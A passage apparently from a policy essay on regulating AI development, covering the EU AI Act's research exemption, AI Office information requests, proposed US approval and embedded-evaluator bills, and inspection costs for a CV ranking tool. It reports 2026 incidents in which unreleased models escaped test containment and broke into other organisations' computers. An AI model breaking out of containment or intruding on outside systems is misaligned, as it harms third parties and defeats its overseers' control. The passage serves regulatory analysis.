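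Both controls failed in these cases. The tests lacked secure containment, and human supervision did not prevent the damage. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. If that is accurate, the people in charge had the information and the power to stop training but did not act, and inspecting a stop button would not have revealed this failure.

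The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests about the break-ins followed in October, according to Stanciuc. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

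On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. No formal proceedings had opened by 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), also excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Huxiu concludes that the duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, so they do not cover the unreleased models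 that escaped. Constantin cites lawyers who also think the Act does not cover such testing.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view and warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The Act's text gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Under Recital 97, purely internal uses should be exempt from the duties only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that breaks into another organisation's computers may well affect people's rights.

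The exemption in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but a test that accidentally reached Hugging Face's servers probably would not lose the exemption on that ground. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data, and an accidental escape fits this definition badly.

The Commission's case is therefore strongest if the model later went on sale, because the company then had to assess risks that arose during development, and an escape is clear evidence of such a risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption is much harder to overcome for a model that a company never intends to release. This gap matters most for powerful models, because testing one can harm outsiders before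 any customer uses it. Other laws, such as those against hacking, still apply, but they punish the intrusion without requiring safer tests.

The exemption has less practical effect for the ranking tool. The provider can run its laboratory tests without supervision, but it must have the results on file when it starts selling the tool. To test the tool on a live vacancy, it needs a plan that the authority has approved, and the authority can inspect the trial unannounced. The provider still controls which laboratory results enter the file. It could run ten tests and record only the best. An authority could prevent this by requiring the provider to register each test plan in advance.

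Some US states have moved further towards regulating development. According to Huxiu, California counts the computing power used for retraining when deciding which models its law covers, and Illinois includes development among the activities that trigger legal duties. The main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, but risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits give some indirect control over training.

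### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

Two proposals in the US Congress would involve the government earlier than the EU does. Neither had become law by 4 December 2026, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

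Under the EU rules, a company can sell a model unless the Commission finds at least an apparent infringement. If the rules required approval before release, the company would have to convince the regulator first, which would give it a strong reason to hand over good evidence quickly. However, approval comes at the end of development, and the models that broke into other systems in 2026 did so during tests. An approval rule would have prevented those break-ins only if it had also governed how companies test.

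Evaluators inside the company could watch tests, read the alarms and ask why nobody responded. They would see failures that reports leave out. But they would rely on the company's staff for explanations and might come to share their assumptions, or hope to work there later. Rotating evaluators between companies and having them report to officials elsewhere would help. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so its evaluators would not arrive soon.

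The same evaluators would make little sense at a 20-person company that sells a ranking tool. Supervising individual tests, as in finance, would be more proportionate.

### Staff, costs and small firms

The amended Act promises the AI Office adequate resources and calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but does not specify how many. National authorities are further behind. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) notes in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the Commission's list of national contacts, updated on 7 September, still showed several member states without a designated authority.

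Suppose a national authority has ten inspectors who each work 220 days a year, and reading one provider's file takes five working days. They could read 440 files a year. If they also spent ten days attacking each tool and ten days testing its overseers, they could examine only 88. The authority could instead read 200 files (1,000 days) and fully test the 60 tools that look weakest or rank the most people (another 1,200 days). It should choose a few of the 60 at random, because otherwise a provider with an excellent file would know that nobody would test its tool.

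Inspections burden small providers most. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that unclear standards weigh particularly on small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department, and may discourage them from using AI at all. The 2026 amendments let smaller companies submit technical documentation in a simplified form. They also scale the quality management system to a company's size without lowering the required level of protection. A shorter form saves honest vendors time, but if it omits the details of failed attacks, inspectors lose the part of the file most useful for choosing what to test.

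Fines are also lower for small firms, for which the maximum for most breaches is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A vendor with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000, while the 60-day red-team exercise for the ranking tool would cost €48,000. If the authority tests one vendor in ten each year and every inspection leads to the maximum fine, a vendor that skips the exercise would pay an average of €6,000 a year in fines, so one that considered only the fine would skip it.

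Being ordered to withdraw the tool from the market, or losing customers after the authority publishes its findings, would cost the vendor far more than a fine. But neither will happen unless an inspection can detect the work the vendor skipped. Raising the fine for small firms could ruin some that made an honest mistake. Testing every vendor's tool each year with a shared, secret set of altered CVs would be a better remedy, because a vendor that had skipped its own tests could expect the authority to find out within a year.
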